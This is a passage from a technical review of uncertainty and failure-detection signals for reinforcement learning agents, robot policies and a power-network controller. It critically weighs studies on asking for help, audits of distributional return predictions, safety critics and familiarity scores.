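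### Missing information or a poor rule

A signal can fail because the policy lacks the necessary information, or because the signal does not extract it. Trinh and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their results also support the second. Their policy that decided when to ask using only the agent's features scored far higher than asking based on entropy or Deep SVDD, or asking at random. The features must have contained a good deal of information about when help would be useful, even if that information was about ledges and not coins.

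In a YRC-Bench task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, a policy trained in the altered environment to decide when to ask for help scored 0.83 with only the agent's action probabilities as input. The best ordinary method, which applied a threshold to a signal computed from the same network outputs, scored 0.73. Trained policies did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the altered environment helped little in most environments, although CoinRun was an exception. The main weakness of the ordinary methods was therefore that they applied a single threshold to a single number.

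These policies were trained with the expert in the altered environment. Their results show that better rules exist, but not that an engineer could find one beforehand.

Extra information does not necessarily improve a threshold rule either. The raw images in CoinRun contain the coin, yet Deep SVDD did worse with them than with the agent's features. A detector fitted to normal images cannot learn from them that a misplaced coin matters more than an unusual background. The policies trained in the altered environment learned this from reward, and in 15 of the 19 YRC-Bench environments they did better with raw observations than with only the agent's features or outputs. The difference was small in the grid worlds, where the features already contained most of the relevant information.

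It is harder to tell whether the CoinRun agent's features lack information about the coin. The policy that used those features asked for help about half as often with the coin present as with it absent, so its requests were correlated with the coin's presence. The direction is odd, because coins tend to lie on ledges, and a policy that asks near ledges should therefore ask more often when the coin is present. The difference might come from where in a level the coin usually comes into view. A policy that can earn a high reward by responding to ledges gains little from using weak information about the coin, so its behaviour cannot show that the information is absent. A more direct test would be to train a small network to predict the coin's position from the features.

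Studies of similar agents give mixed evidence. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on CoinRun with the coin always at the end, and found a feature in the third of its five convolutional layers that responded to coins. The network's estimate of its chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. A network could therefore detect the coin in a middle layer and lose most of that information by the penultimate layer, which Trinh and colleagues examined.

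Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin and found no discernible difference. However, the agent missed the coin less often than they calculated it would if it treated the coin as invisible. The coin seems to have influenced the agent's actions somewhat, though not enough to change its goal.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest counterexample. It studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. Yet 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place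 in that maze, the agent's preferred action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

An agent can therefore go to the wrong place even though its network represents the right one. The maze result does not transfer directly to CoinRun. During training, the cheese moved around within a 5-by-5 region, so tracking it was useful, but the coin was always beside the wall. It is well established that simple thresholds were poor rules for deciding when the CoinRun agent should ask for help. It is plausible but untested that the agent's features do not represent the coin.

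### Language models as the expert

Three studies from 2026 replace the expert with a language model. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), an agent in the game FrozenLake must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The signal is the entropy of the action probabilities averaged over 100 dropout passes. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, a language model receives a description of the nearby cells and the agent's intended action, and can replace that action.

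The language model brought no real improvement on new maps of the same size as in training. The researchers then tested agents trained on 8-by-8 maps on smaller ones. The agents alone almost never reached the goal, but with a 32-billion-parameter language model they succeeded on 95% of the 4-by-4 maps and 58% of the 7-by-7 maps. However, the agents called the language model on every step, with every language model and map size in this test. The constantly high signal may have been correct for unfamiliar maps, but an agent that always asked for help would have had the same results.

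Gavenski and colleagues gave the language model a larger role in a system called PACT. A small language model with 2 billion parameters plans a complete route, a simulator checks the route for holes, and the agent follows it. The signal is the mutual information across dropout passes, which measures how much the passes disagree. The table shows the average reward, which is the share of runs that reached the goal. ASK is the method from the earlier study, used with the same small language model.

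| Method | 6-by-6 map | 6-by-6 map with slippery ice | 8-by-8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

PACT's success is weak evidence that its uncertainty signal is useful. The language model starts planning at the beginning of the run, and the agent follows the planned route as soon as it passes the checks, however certain the agent is. A signal above the threshold only makes the agent wait for the plan. The planner also receives the whole map, and the simulator uses rules that the researchers wrote by hand. ASK, which uses its signal to decide when to call the same language model, did slightly worse than the trained agent alone in all three settings.

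The threshold is also less selective than it sounds. Gavenski and colleagues set it at 0.1, just above the average uncertainty of 0.09 on a separate set of maps, so that only unfamiliar observations would exceed it. But the share of steps above the threshold can vary widely for the same average. It would be 44% if uncertainty were spread evenly between 0 and 0.18, but 10% if uncertainty were 0.02 on nine steps out of ten and 0.72 on the tenth.

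In *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees only part of its surroundings. ASK+, the new version of ASK, keeps the entropy signal but gives the language model a map of the explored area and a history of the agent's moves, and lets it reason briefly. In FourRooms, a maze of four connected rooms, the agent alone succeeded in 53% of runs, the original ASK in 54 to 55% and ASK+ in up to 70%. The researchers kept the threshold fixed when they compared prompts, so the gain came from the prompt rather than from better timing. In DoorKey, the improvement from 89% to 93% is only four runs out of 100, which could be chance.

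They also tested agents saved at earlier stages of training. In FourRooms, the weakest agent called the smaller of two language models on 55% of steps, and the fully trained agent called it on 20%. They take this as evidence that the signal identifies unreliable policies. But they chose a new threshold for each agent, and the fully trained agent's threshold was higher (0.48 versus 0.35), which would reduce its calls even if the signal were the same.

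Lowering the threshold so that the agent called the language model more often reduced its reward in both FourRooms and DoorKey. This shows that too much advice from a weak adviser is harmful, but any limit on the number of calls might have prevented the harm. None of the three studies includes an agent that calls the language model equally often but at random times, so they cannot show whether using uncertainty to time the calls works better than chance.

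## Checks of value-based uncertainty against actual returns

Researchers can check value estimates more directly than most signals because value estimates predict a measurable quantity. If a simulator can save its state, researchers can run the policy many times from a saved state and compare the actual returns (total discounted rewards) with the prediction.

### Predicting a whole distribution of returns

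An ordinary value network predicts only the average return. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) defines distributional reinforcement learning as predicting the probability of every possible return. An action that always returns 5 and one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability have the same average return but different distributions.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced QR-DQN, which outputs a list of estimated return quantiles for each action. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the number that 90% of returns fall below. Training penalizes an estimate of this quantile nine times as heavily per unit for being too low as for being too high, so the penalties balance when 10% of returns lie above the estimate. As in ordinary value learning, the training targets build on the network's own estimates for the next state.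 The related algorithm C51 instead assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns, and IQN, also related, takes the quantile level as an extra input.

In a familiar state, the spread of the quantiles should measure aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment. In an unfamiliar state, training does not determine the individual quantiles, so their spread also depends on how the network extrapolates. A large spread can therefore result from randomness in the environment or from a lack of data.

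### Separating randomness from ignorance

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with several networks that each predict the quantiles:

epistemic variance = average over quantiles of the variance across networks

aleatoric variance = variance over quantiles of the average across networks

Suppose two networks each predict a low and a high quantile for the same action:

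| | Low quantile | High quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 10 |
| Network B | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 8 |
| Variance across networks | 4 | 4 |

The epistemic variance is 4, and the aleatoric variance is 9, the variance of 2 and 8. They add up to 13, the variance of all four predictions. The variance within a single network is a poor substitute for the aleatoric variance. It is 25 for network A and 1 for network B, and their average of 13 also includes the epistemic variance.

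When only two networks are sampled from all those that would fit the data, the variance around their own average underestimates the true variance by half on average. Clements and colleagues therefore estimate the epistemic part as half the mean squared difference between the two networks' predictions and the aleatoric part as the covariance of those predictions. In the example, these are 8 and 5, which still add to 13. Later work, including *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), applies the decomposition to larger ensembles.

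One test of the estimates used a small grid with a cliff. A path along the ledge returned 4.8 on average, but wind could blow the agent off. A safer path always returned 4. Agents that penalized aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safer path, and those that used the covariance fell less often during training than those that used one network's spread. The test covered only learning, so it doesn't show whether the estimates can provide useful warnings after training.

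The epistemic part is also limited as a warning signal because the networks share their training targets. As Clements and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore measures only "one-step" uncertainty, not uncertainty about later states.

### Restarting the game 2,000 times

Early checks of learned return distributions used small environments. The 2017 paper on QR-DQN tested a simple version of its method in a windy grid and found that the learned distributions approximated the true ones, which were estimated from 1,000 simulated runs per state. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) found larger errors in another grid and advised against basing risk-aware policies on distributions learned in one common way.

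Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger check on three MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for risk trade-offs, where one action's good outcomes are better than the other's but its bad outcomes are worse, and measured them with the excess Wasserstein gap. This gap is the Wasserstein distance between the two actions' return distributions minus the difference between their means. For two equally long lists of equally likely returns, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between returns in the same position after sorting.

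| Returns of action A | Returns of action B | Wasserstein distance | Difference in means | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 | 0 or 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, A is safer but B has the higher maximum. In the bottom row, A is better at every quantile, so there is no trade-off. Prasad shows that the gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.

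The audit of each agent works as follows:

1. Let the trained agent play, with 5% random actions, and collect 2,000 different states. Save copies of the simulator at up to 16 visits to each state.
2. In each state, take the two actions with the highest predicted averages and compute the gap between their learned distributions. Rank the states by this gap.
3. Choose 49 states from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
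4. For each of the two actions in a chosen state, restart the simulator 2,000 times with fresh random numbers. Force the action, then follow the policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
5. Compute the gap between the actual returns and compare it with the learned gap.

Prasad counts a predicted trade-off as refuted if the learned gap exceeds 97.5% of the gaps obtained by repeatedly resampling the actual returns. A trade-off counts as confirmed if the actual gap is larger than chance would produce between two halves of the same action's returns. Both tests correct for the number of states examined. A trade-off with a small learned gap may be neither refuted nor confirmed.

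### Predicted risks that were not there

The audit covered 33 agents. The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking that the simulations refuted:

| Algorithm | Agents | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 15 | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 9 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 9 | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After the correction, the simulations did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. For QR-DQN, the correlation between learned and actual gaps was between −0.04 and 0.02 in each game.

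The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the agent could no longer save the ball. All 2,000 continuations gave the same return, yet the learned gap was as high as 0.44. These states made up 20% of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN.

Picking the largest predicted gaps also picks the largest errors, so a high refutation rate among them is partly a selection effect. When Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's learned gaps among the audited states, the simulations refuted 81% of the largest gaps, compared with 79% for the network's real ranking, so that ranking was no better than a random one.

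To check that the audit could detect real risks, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus g, decided by a fair coin. The agent observes g, which ranges from 0 to 2. The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had g = 0, so they contained no gamble. Learned gaps correlated with actual gaps at 0.92. In a version with smaller gambles, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real ones, including those with g = 0.05.

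The smaller gambles also show that the learned gaps are hard to interpret. In the corridor with g = 0.4, the average learned gap was 0.165, about half the actual 0.350. The top-ranked gaps for three QR-DQN agents in Breakout averaged a similar 0.181, but the simulations refuted 83% of them. A single threshold would therefore not work for both, because gaps of about this size reflected real gambles in the corridor but mostly errors in Breakout.

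The near-zero correlations in the MinAtar games are weaker evidence. Prasad accepts that those games may contain almost no real trade-offs. If so, the actual gaps hardly vary, and even a fairly good predictor could correlate only weakly with them. The refuted predictions are still wrong, but there may be few chances to make a correct one in these games.

### Whether the learned risks help to choose an action

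Prasad also examined top-ranked states in which one action was measurably safer, judged by the average of its worst 10% of returns. In Breakout, choosing by QR-DQN's learned distributions picked the safer action in 81% of these states, while choosing the action with the higher predicted average did so in 44%. In Seaquest the figures were 34% and 63%, and in Asterix they were 52% and 48%. Each comparison used only about 30 states, but the contrast between Breakout and Seaquest is large. An engineer could not tell from the learned distributions whether choosing by them would pick the safer action more often than choosing by the predicted average.

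Agents' predictions did not improve as their scores rose. Between 500,000 and 3 million training steps, the average Breakout score rose from 8.6 to 14.4, but the share of top-ranked gaps that were refuted stayed above 80%. The errors also differed between agents. Other QR-DQN agents trained on the same game typically reproduced only 3.8% of the size of a top-ranked gap.

Such disagreement between agents separated refuted top-ranked gaps from unrefuted ones with an AUROC of 0.48, which is about chance level. However, the simulations had not confirmed the unrefuted gaps either, so the test may have compared one set of false predictions with another.

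### Ensembling, risk-sensitive training and recalibration

Prasad tried three remedies. One averaged the quantiles of five networks trained on shared experience. Another trained the agent to maximize the average of its worst 25% of returns. The refuted shares in the top 2% were as follows:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member of the ensemble | 95% | 100% | 95% |
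| Average of five members | 81% | 98% | 57% |
| Agent trained to avoid risk | 98% | 95% | 88% |

Averaging helped in two games and led to eight confirmed trade-offs, all in Breakout. Training the agent to avoid risk led to none.

The third remedy, recalibration, used some of the audited states to fit a rule that converts learned gaps into actual ones and never reverses their order. In the corridor, it kept 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In the MinAtar games, it lowered the refutation rate only by shrinking the top gaps to 12–22% of their size, and it identified no real trade-offs. The evidence does not establish Prasad's conclusion that the learned distributions are uninformative and not just wrongly scaled. If the actual gaps are nearly all zero, any good rule must shrink the predictions towards zero, whatever the network would do in a state with a real gamble. The Breakout result also shows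 that the distributions contained some useful information about risk.

### Two errors that produced false audits

In the first version of the audit, Prasad concluded that all the predicted risk was false. Copying the simulator had also copied its random-number generator, so every restart repeated the same random events. The mistake became apparent because a game with random events looked completely deterministic. The final audit gives each copy a new random seed.

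The second version had the opposite flaw and appeared to confirm two-thirds of the predictions. The excess gap cannot be negative, so random differences between two samples always increase it. In one Breakout state, two samples of 200 returns from the same distribution had an average gap of about 0.07, above the fixed threshold of 0.05. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 2,000 returns it would be about 0.02. The final audit also replaced the fixed threshold with a separate test for each state.

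### Familiar randomness and unfamiliar inputs

Prasad's audit tests predictions about randomness in states that agents reach in their normal environment. It includes no OOD inputs, so it does not test whether the spread of average values across an ensemble rises on them. The bootstrapped value networks of Sedlmeier's team could detect an altered grid even if every distribution in the audit were wrong.

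One small experiment suggests that the quantile spread can respond to unfamiliar conditions. In *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) trained a QR-DQN agent on CartPole with a pole of length 0.5, then changed the length. The spread is the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the predicted return, averaged over the second half of 100 episodes.

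| Pole length | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 2.64 | 2.19 | 1.45 | 1.03 |

CartPole's physics are deterministic, so randomness in the environment cannot explain the increase. But the spread peaked at length 2 and then fell, even though longer poles differ more from the original. It also tripled at length 0.1, where the agent still balanced the pole for all 500 steps. The results come from one agent and include no AUROC or false-alarm rate. An alarm could not use the same average, because it covers the second half of an episode, and the halfway point is known only once the episode ends.

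### Do low value estimates predict failure?

An operator may care more about whether the policy will succeed than about the spread of possible returns. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, with no discounting, the correct value is the probability of success. A critic could then serve as a failure detector, but checks against actual outcomes give mixed results.

*VinePPO* (2024) checked the critic of a PPO-trained language model against repeated continuations from the same reasoning steps. The critic's accuracy rose to only 65%, and for most of training it was near chance at identifying the best next step. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a possible cause called value flattening. The critic is trained towards the same final return at every step of an episode, which encourages it to give all the steps similar values. Such a critic may give little sign of when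 an episode starts to go wrong.

Large differences in value rank actions more reliably than small ones. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), researchers tried several actions from the same state and estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations. The critic ranked pairs of actions correctly 53% of the time when its values were close, and 71% of the time in the quarter of cases with the largest differences. Three continuations give a noisy estimate, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct rankings. The critic was useful despite being unreliable. Choosing the action whose next state had the highest value raised the success rate from 56.9% to 70.4%.

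Critics can also be overconfident about unusual actions. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences for a simulated robot arm, for example by loosening its grip, and ran them to see which failed. A released model's value predictions separated successes from failures about as well as chance, with an average AUROC of 0.490 over four sets of tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that a model trained on only one action per situation can predict the outcome without learning how a different action would change it.

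On one set of tasks, 97.5% of failures had a predicted value of 0.5 or less, but so did 99.7% of successes, so a value below that threshold did not indicate a likely failure. Additional training on altered actions and their outcomes raised the AUROC from 0.495 to 0.743 on the tasks that supplied the new data. On the set with uniformly low values, the AUROC stayed near chance at 0.493.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes comparing the value estimates of cooperating agents. In one failed episode, the estimated reward was about −40 but the actual reward was −83, and the two agents' highest estimates differed by more than a preset threshold. The researchers selected this episode because the agents' estimates differed, so it does not show how often equally large differences occur in successful episodes.

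### Learning to predict failure from outcomes

A predictor can instead learn from completed runs labelled as successes or failures. *SMARLA* (2023) grouped an agent's states by their Q-values and trained a separate model to predict safety violations from the groups that had appeared. In three benchmarks, the model predicted violations accurately and well before they happened. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise found that a model trained explicitly to predict success was more accurate than a PPO critic, although in theory both estimate the same quantity.

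Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, studied how well predictions of a run's success are calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the runs it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. They scored the prediction f at each step with the Brier score, the average of (f − y)², where y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best possible prediction under this score is the probability of success given everything seen so far, which is the value function.

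A well-calibrated prediction can still fail to distinguish failures from successes. If a policy succeeds in half its runs, a constant prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides guarantees for correcting the scale of value predictions after training, but a correction that preserves the order of the predictions cannot improve AUROC.

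Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained their predictor in the same way as a value function. The prediction at each step moves towards the prediction at the next step, and the last one moves towards the outcome. They compared this with moving every prediction directly towards the outcome. The policies were large models that control robot arms from images and written instructions. The table shows AUROC on tasks absent from the predictors' training data, using only the policies' action probabilities or related network outputs:

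| Policy and robot | Average entropy, no training | Trained on the outcome | Trained on the next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated arm | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, simulated arm | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, simulated arm | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Average entropy predicted failure no better than chance, but predictors trained on similar information often did much better. The action probabilities therefore contained evidence of failure that a simple entropy threshold missed, as in the experiments on when agents should ask for help.

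Training on the next prediction did not always help. When a simple feed-forward network took the policies' internal features as input, this training improved the Brier score, which partly reflects calibration, on unseen tasks in five of six settings. But it lowered the AUROC in all six, meaning the predicted probabilities were worse at ranking failures above successes.

The predictors also performed poorly under larger changes. One trained on OpenVLA's runs with the simulated arm had an AUROC of only 0.537 on the real WidowX arm. Its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of success. A failure predictor is a trained network, so unfamiliar conditions can make its warnings unreliable too.

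## Tests on robots, large robot policies and power networks

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a failure predictor for a robot arm that picks up a USB connector and plugs it into a slot. The predictor learns to estimate both the risk of failure and its own uncertainty.

### A safety critic that estimates its own uncertainty

The arm's policy keeps training by reinforcement learning during the test, whereas most policies in earlier experiments were frozen. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and a safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation, such as pressing too hard or touching a forbidden area. If the estimated risk or the critic's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained on human demonstrations of recovery, takes over.

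The critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The first gives the risk, after a function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The others give the epistemic variance of m:

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

Here ν acts as the number of observations behind the estimate. With β = 1 and α = 3, the variance is 0.25 for ν = 2 and 0.025 for ν = 20. But the network outputs ν rather than counting observations, so training does not determine its value in unfamiliar situations.

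To check whether the uncertainty reflects a lack of data, Shithil and Liu recorded 200 trajectories in one region where insertions fail. They trained critics on 10%, 50% and 100% of these trajectories and tested each critic on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Uncertainty fell consistently as the training data grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. The test covered only that region, so it does not show that uncertainty remains high elsewhere.

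They also used balanced accuracy to score how well each critic predicted unsafe runs. This is the average of the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. The OOD runs had distracting objects or a different cable layout.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy, familiar | Balanced accuracy, OOD | Time per decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic, risk only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
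| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.58 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.64 | 8.2 |
| SEVI | 0.84 | 0.74 | 2.6 |

In the OOD runs, SEVI passed 91% of safe runs but detected only 57% of unsafe ones. Its speed matters little here because the robot acts ten times a second, and even the ensemble needs less than a tenth of the time between actions. All four critics need examples of violations for training.

Shithil and Liu also report an AUROC for the uncertainty estimate itself, 0.92 in familiar conditions and 0.94 in OOD ones, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the ensemble. They do not say which cases the estimate had to tell apart, so the AUROC could measure either how well it detects shift or how well it predicts errors.

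The most useful test compared rules for when the recovery policy takes over. Adding uncertainty to a rule based on risk alone cut the robot's unsafe events from 32 to 15 per three-hour training session and raised the final policy's success rate from 66% to 83%. It also cut unsafe events in two simulated tasks, by 34% in pulling a block from a stack and by 14% in fitting a nut on a peg.

Across all three tasks, the combined rule led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone led to about 11% more unsafe events than risk alone (0.765/0.689 = 1.11). The combined rule triggers a takeover when either risk or uncertainty is high, so it is the most cautious rule at the same thresholds. The comparison does not hold the number of takeovers constant, so part of the benefit may come from more frequent takeovers rather than better timing.

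### Value disagreement in a power network

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) trains an agent to run a simulated local electricity network. Every hour, the agent sets generators, batteries and transformers to keep costs low without overloading lines or letting voltages go outside their limits.

The agent has several critics, each of which predicts the quantiles of future returns, and dropout produces several predictions from each critic. The epistemic score is the variance across these predictions, averaged over the quantiles, the same formula Clements and colleagues used. For aleatoric uncertainty, Zhang averages the variance within each prediction. This average also includes the epistemic variance, as in the earlier example with two networks, so Zhang's aleatoric estimate can rise in unfamiliar conditions even if the power network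 has become no more random.

In the first test network, the epistemic score rose for every kind of anomaly. The increase was small for slightly unusual daily patterns and much larger for strong sensor noise and for real demand and solar data from other sources. The score also generally rose as a simulated attacker made more changes to the sensor readings. The attacker chose changes that would lower the predicted return or raise the predicted cost but did not try to keep the uncertainty low, so an attacker who knew about the detector might be harder to detect.

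In the second network, which has 907 connection points, Zhang compared value disagreement with density-type detectors fitted to the policy's internal features. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each score and the harm done in OOD episodes, measured as the reward lost and the extra limit violations relative to a reference policy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

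| Signal | AUROC for detecting OOD episodes | False alarms at 95% detection | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value disagreement, 5 to 11 critics | 0.971 to 0.986 | 5.8% to 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| KDE | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest training points | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

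All the signals detected the shift about equally well, but only value disagreement indicated how much harm the shift would do. This may be because value disagreement is measured in units of reward, so it can be large only where the critics predict very different returns, whereas a density estimate responds to an unusual input whether or not that input affects the return. The result is strong evidence that how well a signal detects shift is a poor guide to how well it predicts harm, although it comes from one simulated network.

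Computing the disagreement requires no examples of failure, but Zhang used some to set the alarm threshold. When the alarm goes off, an optimization program takes over from the policy. With a threshold set to miss 10% of the harmful calibration states, the program took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess violation cost. With a threshold set to miss 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. Taking over in the same share of episodes at random would remove about 76% and 62% of the excess, assuming each takeover removed all of an episode's excess. The signal therefore did better than random selection, but the program still took over in most episodes.

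The first network's detector makes 20 predictions for each decision (five critics with four dropout passes each). Decisions are an hour apart, so the extra computation is unimportant.

### How vision-language-action models differ

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that controls a robot from camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position. It usually outputs a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of these actions before the model outputs the next chunk. Developers typically start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate human demonstrations.

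Most VLAs have no value function, so the signal that did best in the power network is unavailable unless someone trains a critic separately. Which inputs are familiar also depends on how the policy was trained. A reinforcement learning agent makes some of its own mistakes during training, but an imitation policy may see only successful demonstrations, so even a slightly missed grasp may be outside its training data. Results on VLAs are therefore useful evidence about signals based on inputs, features and actions, but they may not transfer to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

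Many VLAs also lack explicit action probabilities. They generate actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action chunk. At each stage, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. Different starting noise can lead to different chunks, so estimating the entropy of the actions requires generating several. Their spread partly reflects the variety of the demonstrations, so it can be large even in a familiar scene.

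### A familiarity score from a single policy

Ensembles can measure a VLA's uncertainty from lack of data, but they require training several large models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the difference between two policies' velocities as the uncertainty signal. The first policy generates an action chunk from noise, and the second policy's velocity is evaluated from the same noise and at the same intermediate points.

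Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked whether one policy would be enough. They stored the policy's internal features for its training demonstrations and scored a new observation by how poorly the stored features cover it. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With one stored observation, it is

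u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ), where k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

Here r is the distance between the new features and the stored ones, ℓ sets the scale of distance, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.01, the score is 0.01 at the stored observation, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. This example has one stored observation, while the actual score uses more than a thousand. The score depends only on inputs, so it is a density-type signal and requires no examples of failure. One version uses features from the vision and language part of the policy, and the other uses features from the part that generates actions.

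The researchers tested both versions on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks for a simulated arm. They first checked whether each signal was higher on tasks where the policy succeeded less often:

| Signal | Rank correlation with task failure |
|---|---|
| Familiarity, vision and language features | 0.77 |
| Familiarity, action features | 0.75 |
| Velocity disagreement between two policies | 0.75 |
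| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.43 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.82 |

The number of demonstrations for a task predicted success better than any uncertainty signal did. At the first of the two checkpoints behind these figures, the policy had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70–88% of runs on those three and almost always failed the other seven. A signal could therefore correlate strongly with success just by separating tasks that had demonstrations from tasks that didn't. That separation is useful on a new task, where nobody has a count, but a strong correlation does not show whether the signal can predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

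Within a task, the signals predicted failure only slightly better than chance. After the researchers added demonstrations for the other tasks, the AUROC was 0.61 for familiarity based on action features, 0.57 for the other version of familiarity, 0.55 for velocity disagreement, and near or below 0.5 for entropy-based scores. This was partly because runs from the same starting scene often ended differently. These differences made up 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no score computed before the run could have predicted them.

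Keller and colleagues then trained policies on all ten tasks and made controlled changes to the starting scene, such as dimming the light, rewording the instruction or covering a camera. They scored the signals first on detecting the changes and then on predicting failure within each task:

| Signal | AUROC for detecting changes | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, action features | 0.86 | 0.79 |
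| Familiarity, vision and language features | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Velocity disagreement | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Results for individual changes varied widely around the averages. Among the changes that the best signal detected almost perfectly, some lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail completely. The signal detected certain changes to the scene only moderately well, although they lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

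How well a familiarity score detects a change also depends on the features it uses. When the arm's reported position was off by 3 cm, a detector that used only the position readings had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.50 for the version based on vision and language features and 0.62 for the one based on action features. Combined features were better at detecting unusual combinations of inputs. When the researchers gave the robot an instruction from another task, whose objects were not in the scene, detectors that each used a single input scored 0.50, while the version based on action features scored 1.00 and velocity disagreement scored 0.97.

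The researchers also used the signals to decide which starting scenes to give to a stronger policy. They scaled the benefit so that choosing at random scores 0 and choosing with perfect hindsight scores 1. Within tasks, familiarity based on action features scored 0.46 on the changed scenes, compared with 0.40 for velocity disagreement. On the standard scenes, they scored 0.11 and 0.07. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of changes, so it was well prepared for them.

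Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes of computing time with vision and language features, 8.9 minutes with action features and 38.8 minutes with velocity disagreement. Velocity disagreement also requires training a second policy.

### Disagreement from small changes to the weights

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) created an ensemble from one policy by making four copies and adding random noise to some of their weights. They gave the copies and the original the same input and starting noise, then measured the variance of the five action chunks. Each copy kept the same weights throughout a run, and only the original controlled the robot.

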